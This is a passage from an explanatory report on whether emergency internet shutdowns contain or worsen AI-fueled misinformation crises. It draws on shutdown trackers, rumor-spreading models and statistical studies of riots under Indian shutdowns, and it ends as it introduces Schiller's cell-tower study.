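# Do emergency internet shutdowns contain AI-fueled information crises or worsen them?

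## What governments switch off, and what counts as an AI-fueled information crisis

In an internet shutdown, an authority orders or causes a deliberate disruption of internet or phone service for a place or a population. Governments have cut service during wars, protests, elections and school exams. One reason they give is that false rumors online could start or spread violence, and AI has made that reason easier to argue. A person with no training can now make a realistic video of an attack that never happened, or a fake recording of an official giving an order, in minutes and for very little money.

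Whether a shutdown helps in such an emergency is hard to establish, mainly because the network that carries the false video also carries its correction. A shutdown stops both, along with the evacuation notice, the reporter's footage from the scene and the message from a relative who lives on the affected street. An early shutdown may keep the video from most of the people who would have acted on it, but if most people have already seen it, losing the correction may do more damage than the shutdown prevents.

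### Forms of shutdown

The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a US think tank, places shutdowns on a spectrum from complete blackouts, through cuts to mobile service and slowed connections, to blocks on selected platforms. A blackout cuts all or nearly all internet access in an area. Uganda imposed one on January 13, 2026, two days before a general election. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) reports that social media, web browsing, video, personal email and messaging were cut off, while a short list of services stayed on, including hospital systems, banking networks, tax platforms and the electoral commission's portal.

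A narrower shutdown stops mobile data but leaves fixed lines running, which amounts to a blackout for anyone without a fixed line. On July 23, 2026, India's Home Ministry suspended mobile internet for eight hours within 1.5 kilometers of Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi where students had gathered over exam irregularities, according to IANS's *Home Ministry orders suspension of mobile internet services near Jantar Mantar* (2026).

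A platform block cuts off access only to named services. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports 94 such blocks in 40 countries in 2025, most often of Facebook (31) and WhatsApp (27). Users can often get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. Throttling slows a connection until video and images will not load. Togo's authorities throttled the internet from 9 am to midnight every day between July 1 and September 5, 2025. In principle, throttling should hinder a fake video far more than a fake text message, which needs almost no bandwidth.

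### From order to cut

Uganda's blackout is unusually well documented. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that a security committee made a "strong recommendation" to the telecom regulator, which then wrote to the chief executives of the mobile operators and internet providers. The regulator told them to suspend public internet access, the sale and registration of new SIM cards, and outbound data roaming, according to the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights' *Press Release on the Suspension of Public Internet Access*. The last two measures closed off obvious ways around the blackout. Starlink had already disabled its satellite service in Uganda on January 1 at the regulator's request.

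Traffic dropped at 18:00 local time, the hour given in the order. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks shutdowns through its Pulse project, found that the shutdown lasted four days and five hours in total. The exemptions worked badly, and one local contact reported that "a lot of local stuff has broken that shouldn't". A week before the shutdown, the regulator had publicly said it would not block the internet. It then ordered a block of Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, which was still in place after 165 days, according to the Internet Society.

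In India, the power to suspend internet service comes from the Telecommunications Act of 2023 and suspension rules from 2024. An under secretary issued the July 23 order, which recorded that a more senior official was satisfied of the need to protect public order and prevent incitement. Practice can be looser than the statute. On July 20, operators confirmed to reporters that they had been ordered to block mobile internet in central Delhi, but The Wire found that the government had published no copy of the orders.

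Operators nearly always comply with shutdown orders, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Digital Pamphlet* (2018), and the orders can be legally binding. (Access Now is a digital rights group that coordinates the main international campaign against shutdowns.) When a government blocks a platform, each provider usually does the filtering itself. In Myanmar, most providers refused traffic to the platforms' numerical addresses, while some tampered with the directory that turns a site's name into an address. A block can therefore work on one network and let traffic through on another. Service also varied by operator in Ethiopia's Tigray region in September 2026, after fighting had broken out there. The state-owned operator's service stopped completely while a much smaller private competitor's kept running, according to Times of Suriname's *Internet restricted after fighting breaks out in Ethiopia*.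 Armed forces can also disrupt access without going through operators, by bombing the power supply, cutting cables or confiscating satellite terminals.

### How many shutdowns

Rosson and Anthonio, who compile Access Now's annual count, recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict triggered the most, at 125. Protests and political instability accounted for 64, elections for 12 and school exams for 11, with some overlap between elections and protests. Myanmar had the most shutdowns (95), followed by India (65), Pakistan (20), Russia (19) and Iran (11).

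The Internet Society's total looks much smaller than Access Now's. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports 916 events in 61 countries over seven years, including 404 in India. At Access Now's 2025 rate, it would take less than three years to reach that total. Most of the events were short, with 70.8% lasting a day or less and 95.4% ending within 30 days. Platform blocks are the exception, since those still active have a median age of more than 900 days.

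The gap comes largely from different rules for what to count. Access Now publishes its rules, and the Internet Society publishes its own in the *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology*.

| | Access Now | Internet Society |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts caused by attacks | Includes airstrikes, cyberattacks and fuel embargoes | Leaves out outages from malicious activity |
| Platform blocks | Any two-way messaging or sharing service; an ongoing block counts again each year | Only nationwide blocks of a country's top ten web services |
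| Doubtful cases | Requires a cause and a responsible actor | Includes unconfirmed local reports, labeled as such |
| First year covered | 2016 | 2019 |

Access Now also tries to count decisions, so it records a series of cuts under one policy as a single entry. This affects the count of exam shutdowns most. Iraq's six exam entries for 2025 cover 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. For the same year, Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists 59 exam shutdowns worldwide, compared with Access Now's 11.

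Neither tracker applies its rules with perfect consistency. The Internet Society's data include a 523-day cut in Yemen that began when Houthi fighters sabotaged fiber-optic cables, which looks like malicious activity. Azim notes in *Cost of Access* that the Internet Society also logged central Delhi's cut of July 23 to 25, 2026 as one event, although officials issued at least three orders to keep it going.

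Both counts depend on what outsiders can see. Courts have required Indian authorities to publish their shutdown orders, so India's shutdowns are easy to count. Myanmar's military has probably imposed hundreds of local cuts that nobody documented. In Russia, monitors have reports of hundreds to thousands of disruptions in 2025, but Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* lists the 17 domestic ones it has sufficiently verified so far. The totals are good evidence that shutdowns are common and usually short, but they don't reliably show which country is worst.

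### What makes an information crisis AI-fueled

An AI-fueled information crisis is an emergency in which AI-made or AI-spread falsehoods threaten to cause violence or obstruct the emergency response. A fake clip that only embarrasses a minister does not qualify. A riot during which a few AI pictures circulated qualifies only if the pictures plausibly changed what people did.

A case from China falls just short of the definition of an AI-fueled information crisis. In November 2026 the Ministry of Public Security publicized ten cases of AI-made rumors, including a video of a glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie breaking apart while people fled. Police said the video caused public panic. *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, repeats the claim but gives no figure for how many people saw or believed the video, and mentions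 no violence or diverted rescue crews. The video would have met the definition if it had circulated during a real flood and sent ambulances to the wrong valley.

AI can change how falsehoods are made, spread and checked, and a shutdown affects each differently. It does little to stop people from producing synthetic media (video, images, audio or text made or altered with AI), because they may live abroad or run the software offline on a home computer. A shutdown is most likely to help by limiting spread, because automated accounts that post, reply and translate around the clock cannot reach a phone that is offline. They can still reach everyone outside the affected area, including relatives and foreign reporters whom people inside may later rely on.

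Shutdowns make it harder to check whether a clip is real. A person who doubts one can search for its origin, look for a fact-check or ask a chatbot, which may be wrong, but all of these generally require a connection. AI also gives people a reason to doubt real footage. A commander whose troops appear in an authentic video can call it fake, and during a blackout few people can show otherwise.

Shutdown counts give almost no indication of how often governments have cut access during AI-fueled information crises. Access Now's dataset records the government's justification for each shutdown, but it groups "fake news" with hate speech and incitement and has no column for synthetic media. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a British research center, has separately counted crises involving AI-made falsehoods. Nearly all measurements of shutdowns' effects come from crises with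 little AI-made content, so applying them to AI-fueled crises requires arguing that shutdowns work the same way in both. This is fairly easy to argue about how content spreads, since a network carries fake and real videos alike, but harder to argue about how people check it.

### Four outcomes

The claim that a shutdown "contains" or "worsens" a crisis could refer to any of four outcomes. Exposure is the number of people who see or hear the falsehood, and belief is the number who accept it. Violence covers attacks by rioters, armed groups, police and soldiers. Wider harm is the damage a shutdown does to everyone else through missed warnings, lost income, interrupted medical care and, rights groups argue, breaches of human rights law.

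A shutdown may reduce exposure to a rumor but raise belief among those who heard it, because nothing arrives to contradict it. People also draw conclusions from the loss of connection itself. In Tamu, a township in Myanmar where the army had cut internet and phone lines during a campaign of air strikes, an aid worker said that residents run for underground shelters when the signal drops because they have learned that it means planes are coming. In a town without that experience, a lost signal could feed a false alarm.

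Wider harm starts immediately and falls mostly on people with no part in the crisis. During the July 2026 shutdown in Delhi, a roadside tea seller lost business because customers could not pay by phone. The Internet Society records this effect along with disrupted commutes. An official who reports that a shutdown "worked" usually means that violence stayed low, which can be true even if the tea seller is worse off and as many people believe the rumor as before.

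### The missing comparison

The effect of a shutdown on any one outcome is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in the same place and time without the shutdown. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from other places or days. This is difficult because officials do not choose where and when to shut down the internet at random.

Nuh, a district in the north Indian state of Haryana, has a history of unrest. *Mobile internet services suspended in Haryana's Nuh owing to Jalabhishek Yatra* reports that officials there suspended mobile data ahead of a Hindu procession to curb misinformation, but left calls and banking on. In a hypothetical example, a district like Nuh has a 40% chance of a riot on such a day, a calm district has a 5% chance, and a shutdown halves the first district's risk to 20%. A researcher who simply compares districts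 with and without shutdowns would find riots four times as common where officials cut the internet, so the shutdown would seem to cause riots even though it prevented half of them. This distortion is called the selection effect, and it arises because officials order shutdowns where unrest is already worst or where they expect it to worsen.

A before-and-after comparison can instead make a shutdown look more effective than it was. When officials cut service at the height of a riot, violence will often fall over the next few days because most riots subside anyway. It would help to know which shutdowns began before the unrest and which began after. internetshutdowns.in, a tracker run by the Software Freedom Law Center in India, labels each entry "preventive" or "reactive", but it seems to apply the labels loosely. It marks a September 2026 shutdown in Punjab as preventive although protests were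 under way, and an October shutdown in Delhi as reactive although it came before a protest.

### Stated reasons and monitors' reports

Official explanations are an unreliable basis for choosing which shutdowns to study, because a government that blames misinformation may leave out the political context. Uganda's regulator cited "online misinformation", electoral fraud and incitement, but Human Rights Watch describes the same blackout as part of a wider crackdown. The day before, the government had ordered at least ten nongovernmental organizations to stop work. Editorji's *Nuh* points out that a September 2023 order in Nuh cited "the spread of misinformation and rumours" but did not mention the arrest of an opposition legislator hours earlier in connection with violence in the district. Papua New Guinea's police minister shut Facebook for two days in March 2025 over "misinformation and pornography",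 when the prime minister was due in court in a corruption case.

Both parts of each pair can be true. An arrest can itself set off dangerous rumors, and a government can fear both rumors and criticism. But governments often give no explanation. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of protest-related shutdowns in 2025, and some apparent shutdowns come with a technical excuse. During protests in Kenya in 2024, providers blamed undersea cables for a disruption that monitors consider a likely shutdown.

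The monitors' accounts also need care. Access Now campaigns against every shutdown, and the "actual cause" in its dataset is its own judgment, separate from the government's justification. When Cameroon lost service during protests over its October 2025 election, Rosson and Anthonio took the quick recovery as a sign that someone had tampered with a cable station. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre treated deliberate action as an allegation by activists. The second reading seems safer, since engineers can also repair an ordinary station fault quickly. Traffic data can show when and where service dropped, often to the minute, but not the motive. To establish that a shutdown took place during an information crisis, researchers need separate evidence that a falsehood was circulating and that people were acting on it.

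## How cutting the network should affect a rumor: models and mechanisms

After the murders in Southport, England, in July 2024, false posts named the attacker as "Ali al-Shakati" and described him as a Muslim migrant. Manzi and Rose (2025), in *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, report that such claims began appearing on X, TikTok and Facebook immediately after the attack. They think the platforms' failure to act quickly may have contributed significantly to the riots that followed. If they are right, that is a reason to consider a shutdown, which affects every app at once and doesn't require moderators to judge whether claims are true.

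### The case for containment

A shutdown could prevent violence most directly by limiting how many people see the falsehood. Someone who never hears the false name has no reason to attack a mosque over it. Platforms can delete public posts, but they cannot read encrypted private messages, so they can do little about a rumor that has moved into family WhatsApp groups.

Crowds should also gather more slowly. Lang and De Sterck (2012), in *The Arab Spring*, describe how Tunisian protesters used text messages and Twitter to tell one another which streets security forces had blocked. Rioters can use similar messages to find unguarded streets. During a shutdown, they have to look for the crowd on foot or hear about it from a neighbor, which gives police more time to call in reinforcements and guard likely targets.

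To work, a shutdown has to last until the danger passes, for example until a procession has ended or the police have named the real suspect. It doesn't have to be perfect or change anyone's mind.

### The case for backfire

The main worry about shutdowns comes from two old theories of rumor. In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumor varies with the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. A shutdown makes the evidence about a reported massacre more ambiguous without making the massacre less important to people nearby. According to *World War II rumor clinics helped America battle wild gossip*, Allport and Postman thought ambiguity arose when people had no news, distrusted the news or refused to accept it. A shutdown takes away news, and people who suspect a cover-up may then distrust whatever the government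 broadcasts.

The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani treated rumor as a substitute for news. In *Improvised news* (1966), he studied how people in a crisis work out together what is happening when formal news channels fail. In his encyclopedia article *Rumor*, he argued that when people want more news than official channels provide, they rely on one another, so censorship "foments rumors". Censorship that people know about also increases demand for unofficial news. Both effects should be strong in an information vacuum, when people urgently want news and reliable sources cannot supply it.

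Researchers still use these ideas, and the framework for assessing rumors in *Rumors Have Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on both. But they rest on less measurement than their fame suggests, and Shibutani concedes in his article that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship in Allport and Postman's formula. *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001) uses a 1990 survey of 1,042 households in Memphis, Tennessee, taken when a widely publicized prediction had led people to expect a massive earthquake. Households that used formal sources more also used informal ones more, as Shibutani had predicted. Formal news was available in Memphis throughout, so the survey doesn't show what people do when a government takes it away.

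Some of Shibutani's observations support the case for containment. According to the article, denials are usually ineffective because a rumor only develops if people already find it plausible. If so, losing the network's corrections does less harm than opponents of shutdowns assume. Shibutani also observed that intensely excited people lose their critical ability and act on reports they would otherwise question, which suggests that a delay could help them calm down.

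A shutdown could also make a crowd harder to manage. Organizers use phones to call off a march or steer people away from a police line, and relatives use them to tell each other to stay home. People who can't reach their children may go out to look for them. The shutdown can also make people angry. In *How do the Global South Diasporas Mobilize for Transnational Political Change?* (2026), an interview study of Bangladeshis living abroad, every participant said that Bangladesh's nationwide shutdown had increased anxiety and fear in their communities. One didn't know what was happening until he spoke to his mother three days later. The participants had mobilized against the government, so their anger may not be typical, but the fear is probably common.

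Finally, police and soldiers may act more violently when nobody can broadcast what they do. Lang and De Sterck point out that new media can expose police brutality and bring otherwise apolitical people into a revolt. A shutdown removes some of that risk for the government, so it has less reason to show restraint.

### A rumor as an epidemic

Epidemic models make it possible to compare some of these mechanisms. The usual rumor model divides a population into people who have not heard the rumor, people who are spreading it and people who have heard it but no longer spread it. Suppose that, early on, each spreader passes the rumor to b new people per hour and that spreaders stop at a rate of g per hour. The average spreader is then active for 1/g hours and passes the rumor to

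R = b/g

people in total. If R is above 1, the rumor grows, and if it is below 1, the rumor dies out. At the start, the number of spreaders grows at a rate of b − g.

Suppose a shutdown lowers both b and g by the same fraction, c. R is still b/g, because the factor (1 − c) cancels. Early growth falls to (1 − c)(b − g), so the rumor spreads more slowly but reaches just as many people in the end.

Suppose b is 2.08 per hour and g is 0.69 per hour. R is then 3, the number of spreaders doubles every 30 minutes, and about 94% of a well-mixed population eventually hears the rumor. Halving both rates lengthens the doubling time to an hour but doesn't change the share of people who eventually hear the rumor.

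Whether a shutdown lowers g as much as b depends on why people stop spreading the rumor. *Theory of Rumour Spreading in Complex Social Networks* (2008) explains that in the two classic rumor models, Daley-Kendall and Maki-Thompson, people stop only after contacting others and learning that the rumor is stale or false. In those models, a uniform cut in contact slows the rumor but leaves R unchanged. *Critical threshold and dynamics of a general rumor model on complex networks* adds people who stop on their own because they forget or lose interest. A shutdown shouldn't affect that kind of stopping much, so it lowers b more than g, which reduces R. If half of all stopping in the illustration is spontaneous, halving contact reduces R from 3 to 2.

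A shutdown can have the opposite effect if corrections depend on the internet more than the rumor does. Word of mouth can spread a rumor but usually not a fact-check. If a shutdown halves b but cuts g by three-quarters, R doubles to 6. The number of spreaders then doubles every 48 minutes instead of every 30, so the shutdown would look successful for the first few hours, but the rumor would eventually reach more people.

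A published economic model gives a similar result for the balance between truth and rumor. In *Debunking Rumors in Networks*, Merlino, Pin and Tabasso (2020) model a true and a false message spreading together among people who can make an effort to verify what they hear. Raising the rate of communication increases both messages but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The ratio does depend on how much people verify. A shutdown makes verification harder, so in this model it should shift the balance toward the rumor. However, the result describes a long-run steady state, so it may not apply to a riot that ends within a night.

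### Delay and leakage

How much a shutdown can achieve depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose 10 people share a false video and the number of sharers doubles every 30 minutes. There would be 160 sharers after two hours and 40,960 after six, so a government that acted at six hours would face 256 times as many as one that acted at two. Real growth would slow as the video ran out of new people to reach, but fast early spread explains why officials prefer to cut service before anything has happened. But they then impose the harms of a shutdown on everyone without knowing whether a dangerous rumor would have appeared.

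Leakage can also keep a rumor growing. In a second illustration, R is 3, with 0.6 from offline contact and 2.4 from online contact. A perfect shutdown leaves 0.6, and the rumor dies out. If 20% of online spread survives because people get round the shutdown, for example with a VPN, a foreign SIM card or a satellite link, R is 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 1.08 and the rumor still grows. To bring R below 1, the shutdown has to stop more than five-sixths of online spread.

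Circumvention rates differ widely between shutdowns. Even Iran's near-total cut, which began on February 28, 2026, left national connectivity at about 4% of typical levels, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). The share of rumors that got through could be higher or lower than 4%, because the people still online may be officials with no interest in the rumor or people unusually determined to relay news to everyone around them.

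A rumor with an R of 1.08 still grows, but it is far less dangerous than one with an R of 3. The table combines the illustrative rates above with the leakage example and adds the possibility that lost corrections halve the stopping rate. It covers exposure, not belief, and assumes a permanent shutdown that begins when few people have heard the rumor.

| Illustrative case | R | Early pace | Share who eventually hear it |
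|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 3 | Doubles every 30 minutes | 94% |
| Perfect shutdown | 0.6 | Halves every 2.5 hours | Almost none |
| 20% of online spread survives | 1.08 | Doubles every 12.5 hours | 14% |
| Perfect shutdown, stopping rate halved | 1.2 | Doubles every 10 hours | 31% |
| 20% survives, stopping rate halved | 2.16 | Doubles every 1.7 hours | 84% |

With these numbers, leakage and lost corrections together undo most of the shutdown's benefit but don't make it worse than doing nothing. If people also went outside for news and doubled the offline spread, R in the last case would rise to 3.36, and more people would hear the rumor than if the government had left the network on. So a shutdown can expose more people to a rumor, but only if several things go wrong at once or most rumors already travel offline. Rumors can spread widely by word of mouth. Shibutani's article recounts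 how, a week after the floods of 1955, a rumor that a dam was about to break emptied Port Jervis, New York, as residents shouted warnings to anyone within range.

### Published models of disconnection

Several researchers have simulated blocking parts of a network to stop a rumor, though few have modeled anything like a national blackout. Zehmakan and Maurya (2023), in *Mitigating Misinformation Spreading in Social Networks Via Edge Blocking*, blocked between 1% and 20% of the links in three Facebook networks. They proved that choosing the best links is computationally hard, but found that cutting links between tight-knit communities generally worked better than earlier methods. Zehmakan, Out and Hesamipour Khelejan (2023), in *Why Rumors Spread Fast in Social Networks, and How to Stop It*, help explain why. In their model, a rumor spreads fast when people belong to tight-knit communities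 that have many links to one another, and neither condition alone is enough.

That is encouraging for containment, because a blackout removes most links between distant towns but leaves those within streets and households. A rumor might stay in one neighborhood, though it could still start a riot there. Zehmakan and colleagues found that measures users carry out themselves generally work better than blocking imposed from above.

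In Zehmakan and Maurya's model, a shutdown cannot backfire. Each person who hears the rumor gets one chance to pass it on, and no corrections circulate, so removing a link can only reduce the spread.

Models that include corrections give more mixed results. In *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking*, Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues (2016) simulated a gullible group and a skeptical group and varied the number of links between them. When people forgot slowly, separating the groups increased the number of believers, because gullible people lost contact with fact-checkers. When people forgot quickly, separation made little difference overall and protected the skeptics from the hoax. Tambuscio and colleagues interpret slow forgetting as a sign of intense public attention, so a crisis that everyone is talking about resembles the case in which separation does harm.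 A blackout separates people by location instead of gullibility, but it also cuts them off from most professional fact-checkers, who are outside the affected area.

Wen, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *To Shut Them Up or to Clarify*, treat blocking a rumor and spreading the truth as the two main ways to contain it. In their simulations, blocking the best-connected users works well only early on, and spreading the truth has a longer-lasting effect. Zhao and Settipalli (2023), in *The Influence of Social User Knowledge Level and Active Communication Channel Control*, name social network shutdowns as a focus of their simulation. Their results on shutdowns are hard to use because they report that the number of rumor spreaders fell when each spreader contacted more people, yet recommend reducing those contacts to suppress the rumor.

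Two models deal with crowds instead of rumors. Lang and De Sterck assume that a protest can recruit only once it is large enough for the general population to notice, and that a shutdown raises this threshold. The shutdown stops recruitment only if the new threshold is above the protest's current size. In their scenario for Egypt in 2011, the shutdown that began on January 28 raised the threshold from 2% of the population to 4%, but it came too late because the protest was already settling at about 4.5%. Lang and De Sterck chose these values to fit the story and call their assumptions crude, so the scenario illustrates the importance of timing but is not evidence for it.

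After the 2011 English riots, Casilli and Tubaro (2012), in *Social Media Censorship in Times of Political Unrest*, simulated 1,120 citizens and 64 police officers. They represented censorship by reducing how far people could see, and citizens moved to wherever they saw the most active protesters. The simulated society had sharp outbursts without censorship but was completely calm 32.5% of the time, whereas under total censorship it was never calm and violence stayed at its maximum.

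This result is weaker than it looks because the model appears to use a single vision setting for citizens and police. A simulated shutdown therefore reduces the officers' vision too, whereas real police keep their radios. Arrests increase with vision over most of the range, which is consistent with a shared setting. Casilli and Tubaro also cite a 2009 simulation by Garlick and Chli in which restricting communication pacified rebellious societies but had the opposite effect on peaceful ones. Before a crisis, an official may not know which kind of society a shutdown would affect.

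### When service returns

A shutdown that ends too early may only postpone the rumor. In the perfect-shutdown example, the number of active sharers would fall from 160 to about 30 after six hours. If service then returned and nothing else had changed, the number would be back at 160 in a little over an hour. A 24-hour shutdown would probably leave no active sharers.

But people who have stopped sharing a video may still have it on their phones. If ten of them post it when service returns, the rumor is back to its original ten sharers, and unsent messages may go out then too. A pause is therefore most useful if something changes before it ends. The police might identify the attacker, or a correction might be ready to go out first. People may also have lost interest, since demand for news fades once a decision or event has passed.

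The models are of little use for predicting what happens when access is restored. In Casilli and Tubaro's simulation, the government tightens censorship when protest grows but never restores access. Lang and De Sterck note that Twitter activity about Egypt grew rapidly after the restrictions ended on February 1, 2011. But on the same day the army refused to act against protesters, so the return of service may not have been the main cause of the growth.

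### Assumptions that AI changes

R is calculated the same way for a real video and a fake one, but AI could change the numbers involved, most obviously the number of initial posts. If an operator uses automated accounts to post a fake video 10,240 times at once, and people share it as readily as they would a friend's post, the rumor starts at the size it would have reached after five hours with ten human sharers. A shutdown ordered at two hours would then be far too late to count as early.

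AI also makes it easy to release many versions of a falsehood. Rumor models usually follow one message, and a correction to that message stops it. Zehmakan and Maurya warn that misinformation may resurface in modified form after someone detects it. With AI, an operator could release fifty variants of a massacre video, each with a different street and death toll, and a fact-check of one would do little to stop the others. This strengthens the case for a shutdown in one respect, because cutting the network would block fewer effective corrections. But the variants also make the evidence more ambiguous, which on Allport and Postman's theory would feed offline rumors after the cut.

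More convincing fakes could help a hoax survive even if they spread no faster. In the model by Tambuscio and colleagues, a hoax has a credibility, α, between 0 and 1, and the more credible it is, the less often people check it. The hoax is certain to die out if the probability that a person forgets it in each time step is at most (1 − α)²/(1 + α²). At a credibility of 0.5 that limit is 20%, and at 0.8 it is about 2.4%. The limit does not depend on the spreading rate, so if realistic video raises credibility, slowing the network would not by itself make the hoax certain to die out again.

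The leakage example assumes that offline R stays at 0.6, which seems least safe to assume for clips that people have already saved or that someone makes on a phone or laptop during the blackout. A person can show a saved video to everyone in a market, and a video may persuade strangers who would ignore a spoken rumor. Phones can also pass files directly between them. One of the Bangladeshi participants researched Briar, an app that connects nearby devices, and told protest groups about it. *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (2026) is part of a growing body of work on phone-to-phone messaging during shutdowns. The same tools could carry a correction, if someone inside the affected area has one. If these tools and saved clips together raised offline R above 1, even a perfect internet shutdown would no longer stop the rumor.

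## Riots and protests under ordered shutdowns: statistical studies

Most statistical studies of shutdowns and unrest use Indian data. Officials in India usually cut service in one district or state at a time, so researchers can compare places that are offline on a given day with places that aren't. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) was one of the first studies to attempt this (a bandh is a general strike). At the time, no national government had publicly acknowledged studying whether shutdowns suppress unrest, although Indian authorities had ordered about a hundred shutdowns in the previous two years of data.

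These studies can help show whether cutting service calms people who are already on the streets or about to be. They count riots and protests, mostly from databases that draw on news reports. They don't measure how many people heard or believed a rumor, and killings by state forces need separate evidence. They also mix shutdowns that followed a false rumor with shutdowns that followed a real event, such as a court ruling.

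### Daily counts in India

Rydzak counted the riots and peaceful protests in each of 32 Indian states and territories on each day of 2016, which gave 11,680 observations. Each observation also included whether a shutdown was in force and how many days it had lasted. Rydzak used a model to estimate a rate ratio, which is the number of riots on a shutdown day divided by the number expected on an otherwise similar day without one, so a ratio of 3.9 means almost four times as many riots.

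The table gives the ratios for the first five days of a shutdown. For comparison, it also shows how riots develop when rioting continues from day to day, with or without a shutdown. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Consecutive day | Riots, by day of shutdown | Riots, by day of rioting | Peaceful protests, by day of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9* | 1.5* | 1.3 |
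| 2 | 4.7* | 1.4 | 2.7* |
| 3 | 5.4* | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5* | 2.7* | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Riots were much more common than usual on each of the first four days of a shutdown, while peaceful protests were clearly more common only on the second. Rydzak argues that peaceful marches depend on organizers who can reach their followers, while riots need little coordination, so a shutdown would weaken marches but not riots. The data better support Rydzak's more cautious reading, that shutdowns do not make rioters stop early.

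The model does not distinguish riots that began before a shutdown from those that began after it on the same day. If a riot breaks out in the morning and officials cut service in the afternoon, the model records a riot on the first day of a shutdown. The first-day ratio is therefore almost no evidence about cause. The ratios for later days are only somewhat better, because a serious riot often lasts several days with or without a shutdown.

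Another problem is that one violent summer in Kashmir could account for much of the pattern. The state of Jammu and Kashmir had 40% of India's riots in 2016, after security forces killed a popular young militant, and it also had ten shutdowns that year. Rydzak's riot model compares states with one another as well as with themselves over time, and it assumes that lasting differences between states are unrelated to how often they cut the internet, which is clearly untrue of Kashmir.

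A third problem is that the databases probably miss some riots during shutdowns, because reporters find it harder to learn about them. Unlike the first two problems, this would make shutdowns look less harmful than they are, as Rydzak points out.

Two petitioners nevertheless used this result in India's Supreme Court in 2023, when they challenged a shutdown in the state of Manipur that had lasted more than 24 days. Their filing, Supreme Court Observer's *Complete Petition in Chongtham Victor Singh Anr Vs State of Manipur* (2023), cites Rydzak for the finding that a shutdown can turn "a predictable situation into one that's highly volatile, violent, and chaotic". Rydzak's figures show only that shutdowns and riots occurred together, though the petition's claim may be true.

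Other studies of India share this weakness. In *Digital Repression and Conflict Violence*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Foote (2018) found more violence in Indian states in the days after a shutdown and concluded that shutdowns cause it. Foote adjusted for protests, riots and military operations, but not for what officials expected to happen next.

Belenkov and Sedashov's Russian-language study, *A cork or a faucet* (2025), used smaller areas and more years. It tested whether a shutdown in an Indian district predicted more protests there the next day, using data from 2016 to 2022. Looking at the next day avoids mistaking a morning riot for an effect of a shutdown that afternoon. Where the results were statistically significant, shutdowns predicted more protests.

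Belenkov and Sedashov also suggest an interpretation more favorable to shutdowns: a shutdown might have broken one large protest into several small ones and reduced the total number of people taking part. They had no attendance figures, so their data cannot confirm this or rule it out. Every study that counts events has the same limitation, since a march of 50,000 people and a scuffle involving 50 can each count as one event.

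The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (2022) summarizes Michael Collyer and Joss Wright's study of shutdowns from 2016 to 2019, which used the same database of riots as Rydzak. They found that the riot count fell by 0.08 with each further day of a shutdown, though not in Kashmir. This is compatible with Rydzak's result, because Rydzak compared shutdown days with ordinary days, while Collyer and Wright compared later days of a shutdown with earlier ones. Riots can be unusually frequent throughout a shutdown and still become less frequent as it goes on.

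Collyer and Wright also found that more riots made a shutdown more likely on the same day, which is direct evidence of the selection effect.

### Which places lose service

*Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) found that Indian shutdowns mostly occurred in areas with lower support for the ruling party, after violence by the opposition and before the military escalated its own violence. An earlier summary, *The Worrying Trend of Internet Shutdowns in India* (Miner, 2023), describes the data, which combined Access Now's shutdown records with election results and the locations of violent events between 2016 and 2021. Physical repression did not follow the same pattern as the shutdowns.

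Miner concludes that governments use shutdowns to suppress their opponents and to make state violence easier. The timing of shutdowns before military operations supports this, but the rest of the pattern has other possible explanations. For example, a ruling party may be able to calm its own supporters by telephoning local leaders, but may have nobody to call in an opposition area. Rydzak looked at state governments in 2016 and found no consistent link between shutdowns and how fragmented the governing coalition or the opposition was, but his test was much cruder than Miner's.

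Whatever the motive, this targeting biases simple comparisons. If officials cut the internet whenever police reports indicated that a riot was four times as likely as usual, shutdowns with no effect would still produce roughly Rydzak's first-day result. Adjusting for the previous day's riots removes this bias only if those riots reflect everything officials know about the risk of a new one. They would not reflect, for example, an army operation already planned for the next morning.

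The bias may sometimes make shutdowns look better instead of worse. Ananyev, Petrova and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Communication Technologies, Protests, and Service Blocking*, found that governments are most likely to block social networks and messaging services when they expect moderate discontent, and less likely when people are broadly satisfied or extremely aggrieved. The pattern appeared in countries with a smaller police presence, where protesting carries less physical risk. If governments sometimes leave the angriest places online, comparing those places with blocked ones could make blocking appear to reduce unrest.

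Researchers have used accidental outages, which avoid the problem, to study attacks on refugees in Germany, but an accidental outage differs from a shutdown that people know their government ordered. The best way to study ordered shutdowns is to find people whom officials meant to cut off but didn't.

### Schiller's comparison within shutdown areas

Schiller (2024), in *Disconnecting Dissent*, used cell towers to identify such people. The paper is a preliminary draft dated February 14, 2024, which Schiller asked readers not to cite or distribute without consent. Schiller does not appear to have released a finished version, so the numbers could still change. The draft matters here because no other study of India deals as directly with the selection effect.

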